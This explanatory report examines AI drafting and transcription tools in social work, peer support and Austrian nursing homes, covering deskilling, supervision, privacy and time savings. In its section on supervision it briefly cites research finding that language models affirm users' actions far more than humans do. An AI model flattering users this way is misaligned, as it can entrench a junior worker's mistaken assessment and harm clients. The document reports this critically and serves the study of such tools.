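The researchers built a prototype on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A worker entered her notes, chose a type of output and clicked a button. Most of the options go back to something the practitioners had said:

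| What practitioners raised | What the prototype offered |
|---|---|
| Turning rough notes into formal reports | The agencies' report formats, such as the "5Ps" |
| Piecing together an assessment | Lists of the client's risks, strengths and challenges |
| Thinking of ways to help a client | Sample plans based on three established approaches, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) |
| Privacy of client data | No specific feature |
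| Junior staff losing the ability to think critically | No specific feature |

The 5Ps format sorts a case into the presenting problem and the predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors. For a teenager who has stopped going to school, these might be, in order, the absences, long-standing anxiety, a parent moving out, late nights online and a close relationship with an aunt. The sorting is partly clerical, but it takes judgement to decide that the late nights keep the problem going.

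The practitioners had seen ChatGPT brainstorm, summarise and reformat text in the demonstration, which may have shaped their similar requests. Fewer report formats would also have reduced the work, but a prototype could not make that change. The practitioners' worries became questions for the second stage of the study.

### Trying it on real cases

Another 24 practitioners, all from the family agency, tried the prototype in eight small groups in May 2024. They brought anonymised files on recent clients, ran them through the tool and compared the results with their own work.

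The workers were happiest with the formatting, and three said they could simply copy and paste the output. When the software misinterpreted a worker's nickname for a client, the worker was content to correct it by hand. New staff also liked the sample plans. One with no formal CBT training said the tool gave "some idea where to start". A supervisor also found that its analysis of a case widened her perspective.

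In its most serious failure, the tool left the risk of violence out of its assessment of a family conflict, even though the agency puts safety first. "Where is the violence?" the worker asked. Other suggestions were plausible but wrong for the client. The tool proposed a family therapy workshop for someone reluctant to accept outside help, and CBT for someone who, in the worker's judgement, lacked the intellectual capacity for it. A senior social worker also pointed out that staff knew how the local parenting workshops ran and could tell which ones suited a client.

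GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But it would still lack any information the worker left out of her notes, and people find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

The practitioners influenced what the tool produced and in which formats. The researchers also invited suggestions for improving it in the second stage, but the paper does not describe a revised version or regular use at either agency. Tan and colleagues did not measure workers' well-being or how much time the tool saved.

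### Learning to assess a case

A tool that drafts assessments helps junior workers most with the tasks they have not yet mastered. They finish sooner and worry less, but they get less practice. A centre director asked whether using the tool would "actually disable our ability to make assessments", and a supervisor talked of "spoonfeeding" junior staff. Another senior worker feared that juniors would fail to recognise a poor assessment and be misled by it.

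In the job demand-control model, the tool immediately lowers the demands on a junior worker. Her control may decline later, because someone who cannot judge a plan cannot make an informed decision about whether to follow it.

Only senior practitioners raised this worry, while junior ones mostly welcomed the help. The senior practitioners may foresee long-term effects that junior ones miss, or they may underrate people who learn differently than they did. The groups also included both ranks, and a new worker may not want to tell her supervisor that she finds assessments difficult without the software.

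Two supervisors, including the one who had talked of spoonfeeding, doubted that the danger was great. Social workers spend much of their time face to face with clients, where they must react at once and cannot go back to a screen. If a worker recommends one thing and does another, the mismatch will eventually show, but the client may suffer before anyone notices.

There is little direct evidence of skill loss in social work. An Open University review of 119 academic articles and 44 other documents found a shortage of robust evidence on AI in the profession, according to Social Work Today. Research in other occupations suggests what might happen, but it mixes two problems. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill that someone once had. A new social worker may instead never acquire the skill, which is harder to detect because she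 has no earlier performance to compare with.

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI assistance. Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

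Studies of temporary access to AI are more relevant to learning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better with generative AI but, once they lost access, did no better than others and sometimes worse. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) lists an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin in which novice programmers worked faster but developed their skills less.

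Recruiters are a closer comparison, since they also assess people. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. Others used it to learn about the fields they were hiring in. The interviews are evidence of fear and reluctance, but they did not test anyone's ability.

One could ask whether social workers still need the skill if software can assess cases as well as they do. Wilkins and Benett (2025) gave 581 child and family social workers and ChatGPT the same 12 anonymised referrals and asked them to predict what would happen. They marked the answers with Brier scores, which for a single yes-or-no prediction can be written as:

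score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

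This weakens the case for trusting unaided judgement, much as Rambjer's Swedish results did. However, somebody had already gathered and written down the facts in those referrals. In the Southeast Asian tests, several failures happened because the software lacked information that workers had about the client. Workers need to know how to assess a case to get that information.

Even routine writing may help staff learn. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, warns that AI tools could weaken skills such as summarising notes, because writing notes encourages deeper thinking. If so, staff could lose skills even if their agency uses the software only for paperwork and leaves the thinking to people.

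### Supervision as the remedy

The practitioners' remedy was supervision, in which a junior worker discusses cases with a senior one. One senior worker said that supervisors should keep telling juniors "to not be married to this assessment". Another wanted agencies to state clearly how staff should use the tool.

The tool could also help with supervision. A senior counsellor planned to use its list of "exception questions", which are about times when a client's problem did not occur. She could ask a junior colleague whether he had tried them and how comfortable he would feel using them. He would then have to think about the questions instead of just copying them.

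Used differently, the tool could replace some of these conversations. One newer worker liked being able to move a case forward without consulting a supervisor. Tan and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise a case for a supervisor who hasn't had time to read the file. That could defeat the purpose of a second opinion. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the software omits a serious risk in 10 out of 100 cases and the junior worker notices none of them. A supervisor who reads the original notes might catch eight. If she reads only a summary that omits the same facts, she may miss all ten.

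Scottish practitioners reached similar conclusions about supervision. *Generative AI, Critical Thinking and Social Work Practice* (Gillon, Weaver and colleagues, Iriss, 2026) reports on three workshops with 16 social workers in the justice system. The participants assessed one fictional case with Scotland's standard risk framework, tried ChatGPT on a second case and then discussed how it had affected their thinking. They described ChatGPT as a "critical friend" that could challenge their assumptions. One said that knowing a case too well can make a worker's view too narrow. Another expected newer staff to use the tool as "a bit more of a crutch", which made supervision necessary.

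A chatbot may be less critical than this suggests. The same paper cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which language models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. A junior worker who presents a mistaken assessment might therefore become more confident in it. She would be safer writing her own assessment first and then asking the software for objections, but Tan's prototype did not require this.

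Supervision also takes time, and supervisors need to know what their staff are using. Practitioners quoted in the British Association of Social Workers' *Social Work Policy Panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) thought that new workers under pressure would be tempted to let AI do the work for them. In *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Stone found that some of the people who train social work students were experimenting with AI, often in secret. None of the participants knew of an AI policy at their employer.

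Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* also warns of "skills depletion" and recommends building AI into continuing training. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025), which the regulator commissioned, reports that participants expected AI to reduce mental load and stress, particularly for neurodivergent social workers. That is a good reason not to ban such tools outright, though it rests on participants' views rather than measured changes in their health.

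### What British practitioners wanted

Some social workers don't want help with assessments. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people in British social work in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. All of them opposed software that guides decisions about clients. They said it could not capture details such as the feel of a house when a social worker walks in. One added that such software solved a problem that did not exist, because social workers already share the big decisions with managers, police and health staff. She found the small everyday decisions harder.

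Help finding services was the most common wish, shared by six people. One social worker described looking for counselling for 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse, at a service that accepted referrals from her borough. That information might be on an obscure web page. Another social worker had made a spreadsheet of local services for her team but could not keep it up to date.

Participants agreed less about other ideas. Some wanted software to sort incoming messages, but nearly half of the frontline workers doubted it would be accurate enough. They were also divided over transcription tools, which British councils have since bought.

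Another proposal would let social workers propose corrections to care budgets calculated by an algorithm. The algorithm currently works out an indicative budget from a social worker's assessment, so staff may adjust their answers to get the figure they think a client needs. Instead, a social worker who disagreed with the figure could enter the budget she considered necessary and justify it. The agency could use these corrections to improve its formula. This would give staff influence over the system's rules, whereas Tan's prototype dealt mainly with what they wrote.

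The interviewees insisted on taking part in the design of new tools, but one who had been consulted on an earlier system said that "not much of it made it into the final product". The interviewees suggested paying people for their time and training a few interested colleagues to speak for the rest. Only five of the 13 were frontline workers, and all came through BASW, so the wider profession may not share their unanimous view.

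### PeerCoPilot and its list of services

PeerCoPilot is an assistant for peer providers in New Jersey, and one of its central functions is finding services. Peer providers have had mental health or addiction problems themselves and use that experience to support other people. Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025, *PeerCoPilot*) developed it with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey (CSPNJ), a large organisation run by peer providers.

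In conversations with the researchers, peer providers stressed that the information had to be reliable. A wrong answer about a government benefit could mislead someone with very little money. The researchers therefore did not leave the facts to the language model. When a provider describes someone's situation, the software works in several steps:

1. The language model picks out what the person needs, such as transport or food.
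2. A second program turns each need into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with those for more than 1,300 services that CSPNJ's peer providers have vetted, and retrieves the closest matches.
3. The language model extracts details such as age, income and savings. Formulas that the researchers wrote from official rules then estimate which benefits the person may be eligible for.
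4. The language model drafts goals and follow-up questions, and combines everything into one reply.

Step 2 is called retrieval-augmented generation. If a need has the numbers a₁ to aₙ and a service has b₁ to bₙ, the distance between them is:

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

A smaller distance means a closer match. The software can only find services that someone has entered, so the providers' vetting gives them real influence over its data. CSPNJ also proposed the framework for setting goals. But the paper does not say that providers could have decided against building the tool.

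Several small studies of PeerCoPilot involved a total of 15 peer providers and six service users. In the main study, nine providers and all six service users tried both PeerCoPilot and a standard language model on invented cases, without knowing which was which. All nine providers said they would use PeerCoPilot. Six preferred its goals and follow-up questions. Four thought it found better services, and one preferred the services the standard model found.

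The service users all supported providers' use of PeerCoPilot, but they tended to prefer the plain model because its answers were simpler. Some service users took part through a translator, and Mo and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison. Providers also found some of PeerCoPilot's answers too long, so the service users' criticism is probably partly justified.

In a separate check of the recommended services, PeerCoPilot gave correct contact details every time, while the plain model did so 56% of the time. But expert peer providers rated the plain model's suggestions more useful in a housing case (4.4 out of 5 against 3.7), because PeerCoPilot's vetted database had few housing services. In a health case, they rated PeerCoPilot's higher (4.5 against 4.1). PeerCoPilot's reliability therefore depends on somebody keeping the list complete and up to date, which the British social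 worker with the spreadsheet had been unable to do.

In a timed pilot, three providers wrote wellness plans with and without PeerCoPilot. Their average time fell from 10 minutes 20 seconds without the tool to 9 minutes 25 seconds with it, and an expert judged the plans written with it more specific. With so few people, chance could easily explain a difference of 55 seconds. At the time of the paper, five to ten providers at CSPNJ were using the tool in their daily work, and two other organisations had expressed interest.

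### What peer specialists and service users fear

People can be willing to use a tool after a short trial and still have serious reservations about it. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), Peng, Raman and colleagues asked 16 of CSPNJ's peer specialists and 10 service users about AI in peer support more generally. They used unfinished comic strips, which people can discuss and complete without technical knowledge or strong reading skills. Specialists and service users met in separate groups so they could speak freely.

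Both groups thought AI could draft notes, explain benefits in plain language and produce a short list of relevant services where a search engine gives too many. One service user hoped it could help with questions for the Social Security office, which never answered the phone.

Several fears were about advice that ignores poverty. Someone who does not know where he will sleep cannot follow advice to get eight hours' sleep, and a service in the next town is useless without a bus. Specialists also expected software to use clinical words like "patient", which they avoid because they support people as equals. Both groups worried about who might see details of immigration status or criminal records.

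If the software made a mistake, the specialist would probably get the blame. Service users would try it because they trusted her, so bad advice could damage their trust in her as well. One specialist feared that a colleague would sit typing in front of someone "instead of building that relationship".

Peer specialists often lack clinical credentials, and their authority comes from having lived through problems similar to those of the people they support. The worry about skill was therefore that if an organisation trained new specialists mainly to operate software, they might not learn how to use their own experience to help others.

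The participants proposed several remedies:

- The specialist listens first and brings in AI later, perhaps only between meetings.
- She treats its answer as a hypothesis and checks it. One participant had received two wrong web addresses for a housing authority, along with a dead phone number.
- She puts any advice in her own words.
- Service users can refuse the use of AI or limit it to certain tasks.
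- Experienced specialists help to train and audit the system from the beginning.

Most of these are rules for using the software, which a better model would not provide. Following them also takes time, so a specialist who checks every phone number and rewrites every answer may save little of the time the software was supposed to free up.

One specialist said that success should depend more on whether people feel respected and have the final say than on time saved. Neither the PeerCoPilot evaluation nor the workshops measured specialists' well-being, although Mo and colleagues mention high burnout among peer providers as one of the pressures on these organisations. CSPNJ could give the tool's users a burnout questionnaire before and after they start using it, but in a group of five to ten people only a very large change would be detectable.

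## Austrian nursing homes: care workers shape a documentation system

In Austrian nursing homes, researchers from TU Wien, a technical university, built a system that records care workers while they look after residents and uses a large language model (LLM) to draft the care record from the audio. This could spare staff more writing than the assistants in Southeast Asia and New Jersey, whose users typed in what they wanted the software to know, but it also captures everything else workers and residents say to each other. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports on 15 months of this work. Over four phases, 24 care workers and 19 residents took part. The researchers recorded four mock care sessions and then 40 real ones.

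The project used research through design, in which researchers build something in order to learn from it. The team may learn from a new version that its requirements were wrong, or that it was working on the wrong problem, and this counts as a finding. Engineers usually settle the requirements first and then test whether the product meets them. Research through design is good for discovering what people need but less suited to measuring benefits, because the system keeps changing.

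### From robots to paperwork

The study is part of Caring Robots // Robotic Care, a project funded by the Austrian Science Fund that runs from 2022 to 2027. One partner is Caritas Vienna, a charity with its own nursing homes. According to the fund's magazine, scilog, an earlier care robot called ROBEAR never got past the prototype stage. It weighed 140 kilograms, had a bear's face and was meant to lift residents. The Austrian researchers wanted to find out what care homes needed before building anything.

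*Co-design of Robotic Technology with Care Home Residents and Care Workers* (Frijns, Vetter and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops that started from basic functions, such as holding a conversation, and let participants imagine uses for them. *Privacy Agents* (Grabler, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024) reports five workshops in two homes, with 13 care workers and 12 residents. Other accounts give 13 workshops, apparently because several groups met in parallel. A summary by A11y Paradise lists one group for residents, one for care workers and one for both, so residents could speak without the people they depend on in the room. Sessions lasted about two hours and included drawing, writing and, in one case, talking to a chatbot.

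Care workers repeatedly brought up documentation. *Prototype of a Care Documentation Support System Using Audio Recordings* (Hirschmanner, Grabler and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which nurses spent 25% to 41% of their working hours on documentation. When the researchers explained what language models can do, the workers saw a use for them. Reinhard Kletter, who developed much of the system, concluded that much of what people wanted did not require a physical robot.

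The workers thus influenced both what the team built and how it worked, which few groups in the earlier cases managed. But they chose from what the researchers had shown them, and the documentation system mainly addressed the staff's wishes. Participants also imagined a robot that would cook with residents. Laura Vogel, another researcher on the project, told scilog that such wishes reveal a conflict, because care is supposed to be quick and also to treat the resident as a whole person. She doubts that dividing the work into small automated steps will resolve it.

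### Rehearsing with a manikin

Before recording any residents, the team staged four scenes with a training manikin called Nursing Anne. A nurse in another room spoke the resident's part through a loudspeaker in the manikin. The scenes included washing, an accident, help with moving, taking medication, and conversations about pain and mood. The researchers then asked the care workers how they would document each scene and used their answers to list 24 topics that belonged in the record.

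Hirschmanner and colleagues then gave the transcripts to five language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each covered 21 of the 24 topics. The other three could run on the researchers' own computers, so nobody would have to send residents' conversations to an outside company. The best of these covered 20 topics and the worst 12.

A difference of one topic sounds small, but in one scene only the two OpenAI models picked up that the resident had refused medication. The team continued with local models anyway, so at this stage it paid for privacy with some accuracy. (Its later version used a newer local model, Gemma 3.)

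In the first scene, a morning routine of about 22 minutes, the care workers wanted six things on record: a planned visit from the resident's daughter, pain that was hard to locate, refusal to eat, nausea, limited movement and poor short-term memory. None of the models included the memory problem. Nobody had said that the resident was forgetful, but a care worker would conclude it from hearing the same question several times. The models did include biographical details, such as the resident's life on a farm, which the home keeps in a separate part of the record.

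### From recording to draft

Kletter and Koeszegi (2026), in *From Generic to Personalized*, describe a later version, which the team ran in one home for 22 weeks. It works as follows:

1. The care worker clips a small recorder to her clothes and records while she provides care.
2. At an upload station with a touchscreen, she assigns the recording to a resident and marks it as a conversation or as her own dictation.
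3. The station sends the file to a computer at the researchers' university, and the system deletes it from the recorder.
4. One program turns the speech into text, and another labels who is speaking.
5. The language model drafts seven bullet points about the resident, the last of them for additional observations.
6. The care worker opens the draft as a Word file, corrects it and transfers it to the home's documentation program.

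The system combines a resident's recordings from one day into a daily report. It also summarises the past seven days in a weekly report, using the worker's corrected versions where they exist.

Care workers influenced several of these steps. They marked which parts of earlier summaries were useful and relevant, and the team used this feedback to write instructions for the model. The first version told the model to pay particular attention to the activities carried out. But staff already record completed tasks by ticking boxes, so describing the morning wash in detail would only have duplicated that record. The later instructions therefore explain what staff record elsewhere and what to leave out. Workers also requested and received a mouse and keyboard at the upload station.

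Dictation was a larger change. The original design had avoided it so that workers could talk to residents naturally and not have to describe their tasks afterwards. But dictation lets workers choose what the software records, without having to record residents at all.

The workers could not shorten the record itself. Grabler and colleagues note that the law requires documentation and that institutions use it for control. Cutting unnecessary entries might save more time than drafting entries faster, but a university team cannot make that decision for lawmakers and employers.

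### Useful drafts with wrong inferences

Koeszegi reports that all the summaries in the 15-month study contained something useful for the care record, but also inaccurate or irrelevant material. Containing "something useful" is a low standard, since a summary with one correct line would meet it.

In the 22-week trial, two care workers rated 17 daily reports at an average of 3.8 out of 5. They considered 76% of the content usable on average, with individual reports ranging from 30% to 100%. The worker who rated 12 of the reports found information about herself in six of them. She still rated two of those six 100% usable, so the ratings probably understate the errors.

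The most common wrong inference was to mistake the worker for the resident. The worker's voice is clear because she wears the microphone, whereas residents often speak softly and against background noise. In the eight reports that Kletter and Koeszegi examined for this problem, an average of 27% of the lines contained information about the care worker, usually mixed with information about the resident. For example, if a worker mentions that her own back hurts, the draft might record that the resident has back pain, and a colleague on the next shift would have no reason to doubt it.

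In the worst failure, the university's computer ran out of memory while transcribing a recording, so the language model received its instructions but no conversation. It still reported that the resident had no complaints, no pain and no changes in mood or behaviour. The care worker gave this report 4 out of 5, rated it 90% usable and added notably positive comments. Kletter and Koeszegi say that it contained no obvious errors, and she may well have known that the day had been uneventful. But "no pain" is a clinical observation that the software had no basis for making, and on another day the same words could have hidden a resident's pain.

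To see how much work the drafts left, the team compared each one with the version the worker had corrected:

edit rate = number of edits ÷ number of words in the comparison text

The median was about 20 edits per hundred words. Few edits can mean that a draft was good, or that nobody checked it carefully. The second worker called one draft only 40% usable but made only about nine edits per hundred words. Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that she may not have had time for more.

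Language may have been another reason. Many of the care workers speak German as a second language, and their corrections often introduced spelling and grammar mistakes. A worker who thinks the software writes better German than she does may hesitate to change its sentences, even when she knows more about the resident, so the right to edit may give her less control than it appears to.

### What only real use revealed

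According to Koeszegi, using the prototype in real care revealed requirements that had not come up at earlier stages and that showed the importance of values such as privacy and autonomy. The researchers had discussed privacy in the workshops, but Grabler and colleagues found that participants put safety first and that care workers saw protecting residents' health as the highest value. People find it hard to say how much they would mind being recorded by a machine that does not exist yet. The manikin could not help with this either, because it had no real privacy to protect.

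Real conversations contained a lot of private information. Kletter and Koeszegi (2026), in *Privacy at the Core*, analysed 23 recordings made over 11 weeks in one home, with eight care workers and six residents. They picked out the private passages and had a language model rewrite them as similar, artificial dialogues that they could publish. Of the resulting 95 passages, 61 affected the privacy of residents, 21 that of care workers, six that of both and seven that of other people. Topics included holidays, family visits, workers' schedules and views on vaccination.

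To explain what can go wrong, the researchers use a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called contextual integrity. It describes any flow of personal information by five things:

- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- whom it is about
- on what terms the sender shares it

A violation occurs when one of these does not fit the norms of the setting. In one of their examples, a care worker tells a resident when she herself gets up and what she drinks at breakfast. That is fine between the two of them, but if the software puts it into the care record, colleagues and managers can read it too. A list of forbidden topics would not prevent this, because breakfast is a harmless topic. A resident's blood sugar is much more sensitive, but it belongs in the record.

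The researchers built in several protections for workers' autonomy. A care worker can stop the recording at any time, decline to upload it, and correct the draft before it enters the record. The team also chose a clip-on microphone over one installed in the room so that staff would feel less watched, but it picks up the worker much better than the resident.

These protections still rely on busy workers to notice each problem. The team has therefore proposed a "privacy agent", a second program that would remove unsuitable passages before the language model writes its summary. It would be difficult to build, partly because it would have to identify who is speaking.

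### Residents, employers and the recorder

Even with a perfect filter, recording would change the conversation. Kletter and Koeszegi warn that care workers might stop telling residents about their own lives, or talk mainly about the task. Small talk builds trust, and care workers are the people some residents see every day. Small talk also contains much of the information the system is supposed to find, such as a remark about a bad night. If workers become guarded, residents lose some of their company and the system's drafts get worse.

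Residents had less control over the system than workers did. They helped generate ideas in the workshops and agreed to let the team record their care, but the workers operated the recorder and judged the drafts. A resident might disagree with a worker about what is relevant. She might want another care worker to know she dislikes being woken early, or not want anyone to write down what she said about her son. Since most of the private passages concerned residents, it would make sense to ask them to review some drafts too.

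Some care workers in the 22-week trial worried that the organisation could use the recordings to monitor them. Kletter told scilog that even the possibility is a problem and calls for clear communication and transparency. Communication alone does not stop a later manager from changing the rules, so a written agreement would protect staff better, as contracts did for the American hotel housekeepers.

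Such information accumulated easily when Kletter and Koeszegi tried to correct the drafts. They had software compile a profile of one care worker from 13 earlier transcripts so that the model could distinguish her remarks from a resident's. The profile included details of her family, the kind of pet she had and her preferences about the weather, as well as signs of a high workload and exhaustion.

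With the profile, her information appeared in 10 places across eight reports, down from 15. The new drafts were less similar to her corrected reports, but that comparison favoured the old drafts, because she had made her corrections by editing them. Kletter and Koeszegi want workers to be able to edit their own profiles. That would be important because evidence that staff are exhausted could support a demand for more colleagues, but could also count against a worker being considered for promotion.

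### Whether the system helped the workers

The care workers in the 22-week trial generally responded positively. Only two of them rated the generated reports, which they found somewhat better than the workers' own. The extra workload from taking part in the research may be one reason so few did. The workers' influence over the system and their right to switch it off fit the idea of job control, but the reported results include no measure of strain, sleep, sickness absence or time saved.

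Timing the work would at least show whether the system reduces demands:

net time saved = time to write unaided − (time to record and upload + time to check and correct)

Suppose that a report takes eight minutes to write, and that uploading takes two. If the worker needs three minutes for corrections, she saves three minutes. If the software has confused her with the resident and she needs seven, she loses one. (These numbers are invented.)

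Workers would save more time by checking the drafts less carefully, but Kletter and Koeszegi fear that those who hardly engage with the drafts will think less about care and get to know residents less well. The senior social workers had a similar worry about their junior colleagues. Kletter and Koeszegi propose that the system occasionally prompt workers with a question to help them recall details that a microphone can't pick up, such as a resident's facial expression. Each question would use up some of the time saved, and they admit that workers could find badly designed questions intrusive or controlling.

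Schwabe's *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (2026) timed work in German long-term care before and after the introduction of a commercial mobile speech assistant from the company voize. According to EMJ's *AI Speech Assistant Saves Nursing Time*, the findings suggest that the assistant may reduce administrative workload and make work feel more efficient. The study addresses a question that the Austrian team left open, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and voize employs some of its authors. EMJ adds that researchers still need to account for the time staff spend on infection control before they can confirm a net saving.

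## Social workers in Britain: transcription tools adopted to save time

The Austrian researchers spent 15 months working out with care workers what a recording system should write down. British councils have mostly bought ready-made systems for their social workers and judged them largely by the time they save. These systems are AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft notes or reports from it. Social workers had little documented part in designing them, yet many are delighted with them, which makes the comparison awkward for advocates of co-design.

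### From a visit to a case record

Suppose a social worker visits an older woman who has had several falls and, with the woman's agreement, records the conversation. Software transcribes it, and a language model writes a summary. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, some tools can also generate documents formatted for a public body's own systems. The social worker corrects the draft and files it.

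Speech recognition is old, but Parker (2025) explains in *Transcribing trust* that newer foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) have made it far more accurate and flexible. Transcription products include Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which a government AI team made for councils.

Mistakes can enter at either stage, and some are much easier to catch than others:

| Stage | Possible mistake | What the social worker needs to catch it |
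|---|---|---|
| **Speech to text** | A name comes out as gibberish | A quick read |
| **Summary** | The draft contains something nobody said | Her memory or the transcript |
| **Summary** | The draft leaves out something important | Her memory or the transcript |
| **Summary** | The wording makes the client's needs sound milder than they are | A second summary to compare it with |

Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. That is roughly two in five of the just over 200 councils that run social services in England, Scotland and Wales.

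Use varied more among individual social workers. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers. Forty per cent had used AI with direction from their employer, and 24% had used generative AI without such direction. These figures cover chatbots and other assistants as well as transcription tools. Some employers banned AI from face-to-face meetings, while others encouraged staff to use it on home visits.

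### The paperwork problem

The time social workers spend on computers and paperwork helps explain why councils wanted the tools. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional association, BASW. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 face to face with children, young people, parents and carers. About a third spent no time on reflective practice, which means thinking over how they handled a case.

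Social workers do much of this work in the evening. In another BASW survey, of more than 1,200 social workers in 2023, 65% could not finish their work in their contracted hours, 63% worked between one and 15 extra hours a week, and 67% were not paid for their extra hours. The problem is clearly common, though overworked people may be more likely to answer a survey about workload.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer claimed that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. Taken literally, that would save up to 14 hours of the average week in the first BASW survey.

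A 2022 review of children's social care by Josh MacAlister, now the children's minister, recommended reducing paperwork by hiring more support staff and cutting unnecessary forms, as well as by improving technology. The Department for Education also recognised that social workers spend too long on recording because they record too much. A transcription tool makes long records quick to produce, so it gives nobody a reason to ask for shorter ones. Councils find such a tool attractive partly because they can adopt it without deciding which forms to abolish.

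### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

*Scribe and prejudice?*, a report published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes in detail how social workers use these tools. The institute is a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a charity-like company that gives legal advice to people who need care, the study was based on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

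Parker, an associate director at the institute, writes that the social workers were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic". Many said the tools freed them to focus on their relationships with clients. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* also lists better work-life balance as a benefit.

The social workers whom Wassall and colleagues interviewed in early 2023 were divided over transcription. The technology has improved since then, and the later interviewees worked in places where they could try it. But both groups may have had the same idea of what software is for. Wassall's participants opposed software that guides decisions about clients, and a tool that takes notes appears to leave those decisions to the social worker. In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI could reduce administrative work, but only 48% were positive about its ability to aid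 decisions and 46% about its ability to identify risk and need.

Parker found that some social workers used the tools only for transcripts, while others also relied on the summaries. Summarising an hour's conversation takes judgement, because most of it has to be left out.

Councils also gave staff a lot of freedom in how they used the tools. Some social workers chose not to record certain families. Others dictated notes while travelling between appointments, or left the tool running in internal meetings. Having this say in how the tools were used probably helps to explain the enthusiasm. A social worker who dislikes how the software handles a delicate conversation can switch it off, whereas the Allegheny screeners had to give written reasons for overriding the mandatory label.

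The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Thirty-nine people is a small sample for two countries, and social workers who had given up on the tools may have been less inclined to talk about them.

### Where the saved time goes

The government's favourite example comes from Swindon, in south-west England. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports a 63% reduction in administrative time in a pilot with the borough's adult social care staff. The press release also gives average times for an assessment under the Care Act, the law that governs adults' entitlement to care in England:

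| | Before | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversation with the person** | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| **Writing it up** | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| **Total** | 5.5 hours | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |

The headline figure matches the reduction in writing time alone (2.5 of 4 hours, or 62.5%). But an hour of the total saving, more than a quarter, came from shortening the conversation. According to the press release, the tool enabled social workers to spend more time caring for people, yet in this part of the job they spent two-thirds less time talking to them.

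Shorter visits are not necessarily worse for clients. A social worker who types while listening has to keep stopping, and a frail person may be relieved to finish in half an hour. But people often mention their biggest worry late in a visit, and a shorter visit gives them less chance to do so. Whether clients lost out depends on what the social workers did with the hour, which the press release does not report. It also does not give the number of social workers in the pilot or mention a comparison group.

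An invented example shows how differently the same saving can affect a social worker. Suppose she has 18 cases, each of which takes 2.5 hours a week, and a tool saves half an hour on each:

| What happens to the saved time | Cases | Hours per case | Working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool yet** | 18 | 2.5 | 45 hours |
| **She goes home earlier** | 18 | 2 | 36 hours |
| **She spends it with clients** | 18 | 2.5 | 45 hours |
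| **Her manager gives her more cases** | 22 | 2 | 44 hours |

A council that measures only the time saved on each case would record the same half-hour saving in the last three rows. In the second row, the social worker has her evenings free. In the third, she works as long as before but does more of the work she joined the profession to do. In the last, she works almost as long as before and has four more families to worry about and their records to check.

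Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study felt that, so far, they decided how to use the time they saved. Some respondents to the 2025 survey said the extra time allowed them to focus more on meeting clients. The reported gains in work-life balance suggest that some of it also went to rest. But one team leader told the institute's researchers that social workers could have less say over this time if the service brought in targets, such as larger caseloads or quicker appointments. Research in Practice also concluded that assumptions about how social workers reallocate their time need closer examination.

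A manager can reasonably use the saved time for more cases. Families on a waiting list need help too, and a council short of money may have no other way to reach them. But the tool then expands the service, and the council should not expect it to relieve tired staff. The hotel housekeeper Luz Nuñez lost her spare minutes because an app filled them automatically. In social work, somebody has to decide to fill them, so staff can still negotiate how the time is used.

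Besides saving time, the Swindon tool particularly helped colleagues with visual impairments and those whose first language was not English.

### Checking the drafts

Social workers spend part of the time they save on finding mistakes in the tools' drafts. The institute's researchers interviewed some who checked a draft in a few minutes and others who took hours. Parker therefore argues that councils should reserve the saved time for checking before counting any of it as an efficiency gain.

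Social workers have caught serious mistakes in the tools' drafts, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. If a council were considering removing a mother's children, such a mistake in her file could count against her in court.

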